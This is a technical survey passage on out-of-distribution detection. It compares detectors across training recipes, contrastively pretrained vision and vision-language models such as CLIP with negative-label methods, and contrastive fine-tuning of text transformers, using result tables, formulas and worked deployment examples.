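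A detection method can fail badly when the training recipe changes. One modern recipe raised classification accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%, but with iNaturalist as the outliers, ReAct's FPR95 rose from 16.8% to 88.6%. Krumpl and colleagues found that the recipe compressed the features and removed the pattern of activations on which ReAct relies. The recipe includes label smoothing, which had improved detection with Winkens and colleagues' Gaussian score, but it also blends images and makes other changes, so the failure may have little to do with smoothing.

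Krumpl and colleagues consider the top detectors on established benchmarks a reliable choice for networks with ordinary training. For networks trained in other ways, they recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, or testing detectors on the network in question.

### How the contrastive networks did

Seven of the 56 networks were first trained with contrastive or related methods. The source from which Krumpl and colleagues got these networks then added a classification layer trained with labels. The table shows averages over all 21 detectors and eight outlier sets. It leaves out a MoCo network trained for 300 epochs, whose results were close to those of the 1,000-epoch version.

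| Training | ID accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| SimCLRv2 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 41.8% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 85.6% | 49.8% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 69.0% | 84.1% | 50.3% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 79.0% | 63.4% |

DINO and SwAV also match different views of an image but don't push them away from negatives. None of the seven reached the ordinary network's mean AUROC, though SimCLRv2 and DINO had a slightly lower FPR95. The supervised contrastive network did worst despite being the most accurate classifier in the table.

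This seems to contradict Sun, Ming and colleagues, whose supervised contrastive network had a much lower FPR95 than an ordinary one on ImageNet. They used the nearest-neighbour score, whereas Krumpl and colleagues average over 21 detectors developed on ordinary networks. Seven of these use only the logits, and others depend on particular patterns of activation. A network that works well with one or two detectors can still have a low average.

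The choice of detectors may not explain the whole difference. The supervised contrastive network's AUROCs averaged 79.0% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so Sun and colleagues' average of 90.9% would be nearly two standard deviations above the mean. They trained their own network and used different outliers, and either could matter. At the least, someone who downloads a contrastive network and adds a popular detector shouldn't expect an improvement.

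### Images the classifier gets wrong

Krumpl and colleagues also computed the AUROC separately for ID images that the classifier labelled correctly and for those it mislabelled. They compared three detectors in detail, including GRAM, which measures correlations between activations in many layers and checks whether they fall in the range seen during training.

| Detector | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID images |
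|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Softmax probability is slightly better than the other scores at separating outliers from images the classifier gets right, but it does 23 points worse at separating them from images the classifier gets wrong. GRAM's score is unrelated to whether the classifier is right.

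The AUROC over all ID images is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the number of images in each group. At 76% accuracy, it is 85.2% for softmax probability and 87.9% for nearest neighbours. If the classifier were 95% accurate and the figures in the table stayed the same, softmax probability would lead by 89.6% to 88.9%. In practice, the figures change with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' network was 95% accurate, and the nearest-neighbour score still beat softmax probability.

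A detector's rank may therefore depend partly on how good the classifier is, even though both detectors face the same outliers.

### Known objects among the outliers

A benchmark can also mislead if its outlier set includes in-distribution images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, examined the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet. Most had serious problems, and in some, more than half of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With so many classes, a photograph chosen for an object outside them can easily also show an object that belongs to one.

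Suppose a share $c$ of the supposed outliers are really ID, and the detector scores them like any other ID images. If $A$ is the AUROC on the true outliers, the benchmark reports

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}.$$

With $c$ at one half, a perfect detector gets 75%. Its FPR95 is 47.5%, because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled half.

Labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two detectors if they lower one's score more than the other's. For example, suppose 30% of the outliers in a benchmark are mislabelled and show an in-distribution (ID) object at the edge of a cluttered scene. Detector A has an AUROC of 95% on true outliers but 50% on the cluttered scenes, which it treats as ordinary ID images, so its overall AUROC is $0.7 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 50 = 81.5\%$. Detector B has an AUROC of only 90% on true outliers but 70% on the cluttered scenes, because it tends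 to reject clutter. Its overall AUROC is 84.0%, so it ranks above A, partly because it rejects images it should accept.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement. They checked every image for objects from ImageNet's classes and sorted the outliers into narrow classes so that researchers can see where a detector fails. They also provided synthetic images as simple tests, and Krumpl and colleagues used these images as their synthetic set.

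Even with clean labels, outliers often differ from ID images in style or image quality as well as class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to contain new classes with as little of this covariate shift as possible. They found that detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes, and that recent detectors brought only minimal gains on new classes. This fits the sharp drops in the full-spectrum test. It also suggests that some progress on older benchmarks came from detecting covariate shift rather than new classes.

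### A deployment example

Real outliers may be rare, so even an accurate benchmark result needs translating into what a user would see. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector uses a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. At that threshold, the detector also accepts 39.9% of OOD images (its FPR95), which is the figure for joint contrastive and supervised training on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

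| | ID | OOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,405 | 40 | 9,445 |
| Flagged | 495 | 60 | 555 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

About one in nine flagged images is a real outlier. Outliers make up 0.42% of the accepted images, compared with 1% of all images. Whether the detector is worth using depends on how much work it takes to check the 555 flagged images and how much harm the 40 missed outliers could do.

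A better detector would catch more outliers, but the 495 false alarms would remain. If outliers made up 0.1% of the images instead, the contrastive detector would produce about 500 false alarms for every six outliers it caught.

The user can reduce false alarms by accepting 99% of ID images instead of 95%, but the number of outliers that would then pass can't be calculated from FPR95 alone. For a rough estimate, suppose ID and OOD scores follow normal curves with the same spread. An FPR95 of 39.9% then implies that the two averages are 1.9 standard deviations apart. In a set of 9,900 ID images and 100 outliers, a detector that accepts 99% of ID images would flag 99 ID images and 34 outliers. About a quarter of the flags would be correct, but 66 outliers would pass.

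The classifier's mistakes on ID images may be a larger problem than the outliers. At 95% accuracy, it mislabels 495 of the 9,900 ID images. A detector whose scores are unrelated to whether the classifier is correct, like GRAM, would flag about 25 of those, so the system would return wrong labels for about 470 ID images and 40 outliers. Softmax probability would flag more of the mistakes, and that benefit could outweigh a somewhat worse FPR95.

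All these figures apply only if ID images keep the same distribution after deployment. If a new camera caused the detector to accept 80% of ID images instead of 95%, the detector would flag 1,980 of them instead of 495. The figures also apply only if nobody has perturbed the images to fool the detector.

### Limits on what training can guarantee

A high average over many outlier sets doesn't ensure that the next set will be easy. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) study when a guarantee is possible for a method that trains only on ID data. Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ ID examples, $A(S)$ the detector that the method produces from it, and $R_D$ the error rate when ID and OOD inputs arrive according to the combined distribution $D$. The problem is learnable if

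$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S))\right] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every $D$ under consideration. Here $H$ is the set of detectors the method can choose from. In other words, with enough ID data, the method must come close to the best available detector whatever the outliers turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible in several settings, including ones where ID and OOD inputs overlap. To see why, suppose each image has a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ID images, and half of all incoming images are OOD. If the OOD values lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything up to 1 and makes no errors. If they all lie between 0.9 and 1, the best detector rejects that range, and so wrongly rejects a tenth of the ID images, or 5% of all inputs. Accepting the range would let every OOD image through,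 an error rate of 50%.

The training data are the same in both worlds, so the method produces the same detector in both. However that detector treats the range from 0.9 to 1, it falls well short of the best detector in one of them. More ID images don't help, and neither does a better encoder if the two kinds of image really overlap.

The result doesn't rule out useful detectors in practice, because it concerns a guarantee that must hold for every distribution under consideration. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in real applications, and they give conditions under which detection is learnable. A hospital that cares about broken sensors and a few dozen known rare diseases doesn't need a detector for every conceivable outlier, but its evidence has to come from tests on those outliers or very similar ones.

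Contrastive training doesn't escape this limit, because the ID data alone can't establish that unfamiliar images will differ in the ways it preserves.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues criticize the usual detectors more directly. They argue that confidence-based detectors measure how uncertain the label is, and feature-based ones measure how far the input lies from the training data in the classifier's feature space, but neither measures the probability that the input is OOD.

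Bayes' rule shows what that probability requires. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of ID and OOD inputs, then

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

If 1% of inputs are OOD ($\pi = 0.01$), an image ten times as likely under the outlier distribution as under the training distribution has only a 9% chance of being OOD, and an image a thousand times as likely has a 91% chance. This calculation uses the image's density under each distribution, and a classifier's probabilities contain neither.

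Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes errors that no adjustment of the score can remove. They conclude that larger models, more data, better estimates of the model's own uncertainty, combinations of logits and features, and outlier exposure all fail to solve the underlying problem. They also find that generative models, which do estimate a density, have fundamental limits of their own.

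One reply is that a score can be useful without measuring the right quantity, because detection needs only a ranking and uncertainty often accompanies unfamiliarity. Krumpl and colleagues' results support this to some extent. On the ordinary ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated outliers from misclassified in-distribution images significantly better than chance, which they should have failed to do if they responded only to mistakes. However, this result is an average over many outliers, and Li and colleagues' objection concerns those that a classifier's features can't distinguish from known classes. For example, their network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was barely better than chance at detecting dogs as outliers.

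Contrastive training partly answers that objection, because it encourages the encoder to keep features that the labels don't require. But distance is still an imperfect measure of how likely an input is to be OOD. Even in a contrastive feature space, a rare breed of cat may lie far from the training images, and a pickup truck may lie close to the trucks.

Users who mainly want to avoid wrong labels may not need that probability, since an uncertain label is reason enough to check an image.

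## Contrastively pretrained image and language models

Most of the detectors described so far learned their features from the ID data alone. An encoder can also learn first from a much larger outside dataset, a step called *pretraining*. Researchers then adapt it to the ID classes or use it unchanged. Such an encoder may already have good features for the objects it must later reject, because its pretraining data included them.

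### Vision transformers on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of photographs with thousands of classes. Their best network reached an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with an earlier best of about 85%. It combines a ResNet with a *vision transformer*, which cuts an image into patches and computes features for each patch using information from all the others.

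| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 with vision transformer | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

For comparison, the researchers tried an easier version of the task by eye, with only ten classes to remember, and estimated their own AUROC at 96%.

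These networks learned from class labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning, with no contrastive loss, so their best result, 18 points above Winkens and colleagues' joint training, is not evidence for contrastive training. All five had the same pretraining data, yet their AUROCs range from 81.7% to 96.2%, so outside data alone doesn't explain the best result. Architecture seems to matter too, since the wide ResNet-101 classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain vision transformer but was 5 points worse at detection.

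To measure what the pretraining labels contributed, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained with DINO, which needs no labels, and it reached 88.8%. A transformer pretrained with labels, and stopped early so that its CIFAR-100 accuracy was about the same, reached 93.1%. Labels added about 4 points with the Mahalanobis distance and almost 8 with softmax probability. The DINO transformer still beat the earlier 85%. But DINO uses no negatives, so this comparison doesn't test a contrastive loss in the strict sense. Such a test would change only the loss and keep the architecture and pretraining images fixed.

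### Learning from captions

CLIP, a model from 2021, does use a contrastive loss in pretraining. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. One encoder turns an image into a vector $v$, another turns a text into a vector $t$, and both vectors have length 1. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{\exp(v_i^\top t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(v_i^\top t_j/\tau)} + \log \frac{\exp(v_i^\top t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(v_j^\top t_i/\tau)} \right].$$

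The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right text for an image, and the right-hand one is the probability of picking the right image for a text. This is the same matching task as in SimCLR, with a caption in place of the second view. The features the network learns to ignore therefore depend on what captions leave out. If captions mention green tomatoes, for instance, keeping colour helps the network match them to the right images.

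Captions can also cover things that a fixed list of labels misses. *Three Towers* (Kossen, Collier and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to build an image-text model. One trains a text encoder to match the frozen features of an ordinary classifier. The other, which the paper proposes, trains both encoders contrastively and uses the classifier's features only as a guide. When the classifier was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has labels for hundreds of bird species, the frozen features were 18 points better at classifying birds. But they did poorly on cars, because ImageNet-21k has no labels for car brands. These are classification results, but the same gaps would presumably affect a detector that had to notice an unfamiliar car.

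### Detection from class names alone

Since CLIP places images and texts in the same space, a class name can serve as the prototype of its class. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, built a detector on this idea, called maximum concept matching (MCM). It needs no training images:

1. Put each ID class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog", and compute its text vector $t_k$.
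2. Compute the vector $v$ of the new image and its cosine similarity to each $t_k$.
3. Apply a softmax to the similarities and use the largest probability as the score:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{\exp(v^\top t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(v^\top t_j/\tau)}.$$

The formula is the softmax probability with similarities in place of logits. The softmax helps here, although it often hides useful information in ordinary classifiers. Suppose there are 100 classes and the temperature is 1. An image of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.20 to every other class name, while an outlier has a similarity of 0.31 to one name and 0.26 to the rest. Ranking by the largest similarity alone would place the outlier above the dog. The softmax gives the dog a higher score, 0.0110 compared with 0.0105, because it measures how far the largest similarity exceeds the others.

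Ming, Cai and colleagues found that outliers do tend to be about equally similar to all the names. With ImageNet as the ID data, adding the softmax lowered the average FPR95 over four outlier sets from 69.1% to 42.7%. They also proved that the softmax can't raise the false positive rate if the temperature is above a bound, which they estimate at 0.65 for a set of 100 classes. The measured improvement is better evidence than the theorem, because the estimated bound is very sensitive to the detection threshold. The estimate assumes a threshold of about 0.011, but a threshold of 0.0106, which rounds to the same value, would put the bound at 1.05, just above the temperature they used.

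A larger CLIP model lowered the FPR95 on ImageNet to 38.2%, and averaging five differently worded sentences per class lowered it to 35.2%. Sun, Ming and colleagues' supervised contrastive network reached 38.5% on the same kinds of outliers, after training on more than a million labelled images. Labelled images still help if available. Training one linear layer on the larger CLIP model's image features and using the energy score gave an FPR95 of 29.4%.

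Class names also worked better as prototypes than images did. Fitting Gaussians to the smaller CLIP model's image features and using the Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 73.1% on ImageNet, compared with 90.8% for MCM.

MCM did much worse with more classes. Its average FPR95 rose from 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.6% with 100. With ten classes it could separate similar animals, such as dogs from wolves, and reached an AUROC of 98.7% against 20 related classes. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues got an AUROC of only 69.5% from CLIP with the ID names, well below an ordinary classifier. An outlier is probably more likely to resemble one of the names when the list is longer.

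### Adding names of unwanted classes

Fort and colleagues raised that 69.5% to 94.7% by adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to the list and using the total probability of the ID names as the score. For house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. This is a form of outlier exposure that requires only words, but it depends on knowing which outliers to expect. Ming, Cai and colleagues object that a list of expected outliers is usually unavailable.

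NegLabel, a detector from 2024, picks the unwanted names automatically. It searches WordNet, a large database of English words, for words whose text vectors are far from those of the ID names. With $t_j^-$ for the vectors of the $M$ words it picks, the score is

$$s_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(v^\top t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(v^\top t_k/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(v^\top t_j^-/\tau)}.$$

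Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, describe two ways this can reject ID images. A single unwanted word may match an image better than the correct name does, as when a picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns. Thousands of weak matches may also add up. Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the correct name and 0.23 to each of 2,000 unwanted words. Each word contributes less than a thousandth as much as the correct name, but together they contribute 1.8 times as much, and the score falls to 0.35.

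Xu and colleagues' method, InterNeg, compares candidate words with images of the ID classes instead of with the ID names, because CLIP's training compared images with texts and never texts with each other. It also learns from the images it is testing. When an image scores below 0.35, InterNeg searches for an artificial word whose text vector matches the image, and adds that word to the unwanted list if it is far enough from the ID classes. Choosing words this way lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet only from 25.4% to 24.1%, and learning from test images lowered it further to 14.0%. InterNeg uses 16 training images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet, although Xu and colleagues say that it needs no training on any data. Four images per class were enough to beat earlier methods.

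Learning from test images is risky, because an unusual ID image may also score low, causing its own class to be added to the unwanted list. In *TINS*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that keeps the artificial words away from the average image of each ID class. They also split the unwanted words into groups and average the scores over the groups, so that a growing list doesn't lower every score. These safeguards reduced the average FPR95 from 44.3%, much worse than with NegLabel's fixed list, to 6.7%. The researchers chose the main settings on the same four outlier sets, though they report that the results change little over a wide range of values.

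The results of a detector that adapts in this way also depend on the order of its inputs. When the four kinds of outliers arrived one after another, TINS's FPR95 rose to 9.6%. The same image can pass or fail depending on which images came before it, which would make the detector harder to audit.

### Near OOD results in 2026

Those averages cover four outlier sets, one of plants, two of scenes, and one of textures. OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark also has near OOD sets, on which the same methods do much worse. The figures in the last row come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone, using AugMix's blended images, and scored with ASH.

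| Detector | Near OOD AUROC | Near OOD FPR95 | Far OOD AUROC | Far OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 79.0% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 69.5% | 94.9% | 23.7% |
| InterNeg | 82.2% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 17.0% |
| TINS | 82.7% | 57.9% | 96.9% | 13.0% |
| AugMix with ASH, images only | 82.2% | – | 96.1% | – |

MCM scores far below the 76.0% that softmax probability reaches on an ordinary ResNet-50. TINS has the best near OOD result in the table, but it accepts more than half of the near outliers, and its AUROC is only half a point above the image-only network's. It needs only 16,000 ID images instead of 1.28 million, but it relies on an encoder trained on 400 million pairs.

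The way these methods choose unwanted names probably contributes to the weakness. *NegAS* (2026), which looks for unfamiliar objects within larger scenes, uses a language model to generate candidate names and keeps those least similar to the ID classes. It discards "school bus" and "sofa" as too similar. If a school bus is then an outlier, no unwanted name describes it well, and the detector may match it to the name of a known vehicle. Keeping "school bus" would help catch it but could also make the detector reject ordinary buses.

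*Vision Also You Need* (2026) tries to avoid this by treating near and far outliers separately. It gives a multimodal language model images and text prompts, using different prompts to generate names for near and far OOD classes. The method still depends on the language model predicting which similar classes will appear.

### Whether the unknown classes are really unknown

CLIP's training data almost certainly includes wolves, school buses and many of the other "unknown" classes in these benchmarks. If OOD means different from the training data, images of these classes may not be OOD for CLIP. The benchmarks then measure whether it can tell if an image fits a list of names, rather than whether it can detect something unfamiliar. The same objection applies to Fort and colleagues' transformers. CIFAR-10 includes birds, and those networks had already learned to tell hundreds of bird species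 apart during pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

Ming, Cai and colleagues answer this by defining a class as ID if it is on the task's list of classes and OOD otherwise, whatever the encoder saw in pretraining. This is often what a user needs. Someone who runs a classifier of cats and dogs wants it to reject an airplane whether or not the encoder has seen airplanes. Prior exposure even helps, because it makes the encoder more likely to have features that separate the airplane from the animals.

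Fort and colleagues' tests with known outliers suggest that pretrained features already hold much of this information. They gave a linear classifier the CIFAR-100 training images and one labelled image of each CIFAR-10 class. This raised the AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7% on features from the fine-tuned network, and ten images per class raised it to 99.5%.

The definition doesn't help a user who worries about inputs that are new to everyone, such as a disease that no one has photographed or an unfamiliar sensor fault. Good results on wolves and school buses are weak evidence that a detector will catch such inputs. Fort and colleagues' experiment with bacterial DNA is a closer test, because its test outliers were bacteria discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters in unlabelled sequences from the training and validation sets, neither of which contained the test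 outliers. After fine-tuning, its AUROC was 77.5% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 64.8% for an earlier network without pretraining. Detection can therefore be better after pretraining even when the outliers are new, although the architecture also changed. The result is far below 96%, but DNA and photographs differ too much to attribute the gap to exposure.

### Contrastive fine-tuning for text

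Text classifiers also have a fixed list of labels, so one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative will assign one of those labels to a news report. SimCLR's approach is hard to transfer to text because a sentence has no obvious equivalent of cropping or rotation. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) therefore uses class labels to decide which texts form positive pairs.

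They started with RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it on the ordinary classification loss plus a contrastive one. They tried the supervised contrastive loss and a loss based on a margin. With $z_i$ for the features of text $i$, $P(i)$ for the other texts of its class in the batch and $N(i)$ for the texts of other classes, the margin loss is proportional to

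$$\sum_i \left[ \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \lVert z_i - z_p \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\!\left(0,\; \xi - \lVert z_i - z_n \rVert^2\right) \right].$$

The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch, so it needs no tuning. If the margin is 3, a text of another class at a squared distance of 2 adds 1 to the sum, and one at 5 adds nothing. The loss keeps pulling texts of the same class together until their features coincide.

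Zhou and colleagues used four ID datasets: two of film reviews, one of questions sorted by answer type, and one of newsgroup posts sorted by topic. The outliers came from datasets for other tasks, including sentences for translation and pairs of sentences for logical inference. The table gives averages over the four ID datasets, with AUROC before the slash and FPR95 after it. The cosine score is the similarity to the closest validation text.

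| Fine-tuning | Softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.1% / 35.0% | 94.0% / 34.7% | 98.5% / 7.3% | 98.2% / 9.7% |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 90.4% / 46.3% | 90.5% / 43.5% | 98.3% / 10.5% | 97.7% / 13.0% |
| With margin loss | 93.0% / 33.7% | 93.9% / 31.0% | 99.5% / 1.7% | 99.0% / 3.8% |

The choice of score had the largest effect: replacing softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance lowered the FPR95 by almost 28 points without any contrastive loss. Adding the margin loss lowered it by another 5.6 points, while the supervised contrastive loss made every score worse on average. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the supervised contrastive loss stops separating classes once the gap between similarities is large enough. The margin loss kept its advantage with cosine similarity as its distance measure, so the advantage doesn't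 come from the choice of distance. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets.

Better pretraining can replace much of what the contrastive loss adds. The table compares Mahalanobis distance results for RoBERTa and BERT, an earlier transformer trained on less text.

| Network | FPR95, labels only | FPR95, with margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 21.5% | 8.1% |
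| BERT, large | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| RoBERTa, large | 7.3% | 1.7% |

The smaller RoBERTa did almost as well without a contrastive loss as the smaller BERT did with one. Larger networks also did better, but all four are small compared with current language models, so the trend may not continue at that scale.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned every network, so they don't show whether fine-tuning is necessary. In principle, it could make detection worse by discarding distinctions that the class labels don't require. For images, though, Fort and colleagues found that it helped. With one known outlier per class, the unchanged pretrained network's features reached only 88.7%, ten points less than the fine-tuned network's. Fine-tuning also helped with DNA. Pretrained text features might still separate film reviews from sentences in a translation dataset well enough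 without fine-tuning, because these differ much more than two CIFAR classes do.

That difference also makes the main results for text better than they would be in many applications. Texts from separate datasets differ in style, length and subject, and a detector can use any of these. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues held out one class of a dataset and treated it as OOD. With the Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss raised the AUROC only from 75.5% to 76.6% on questions and from 77.2% to 78.5% on newsgroup posts. On questions, it worsened the FPR95 from 56.1% to 61.3%.
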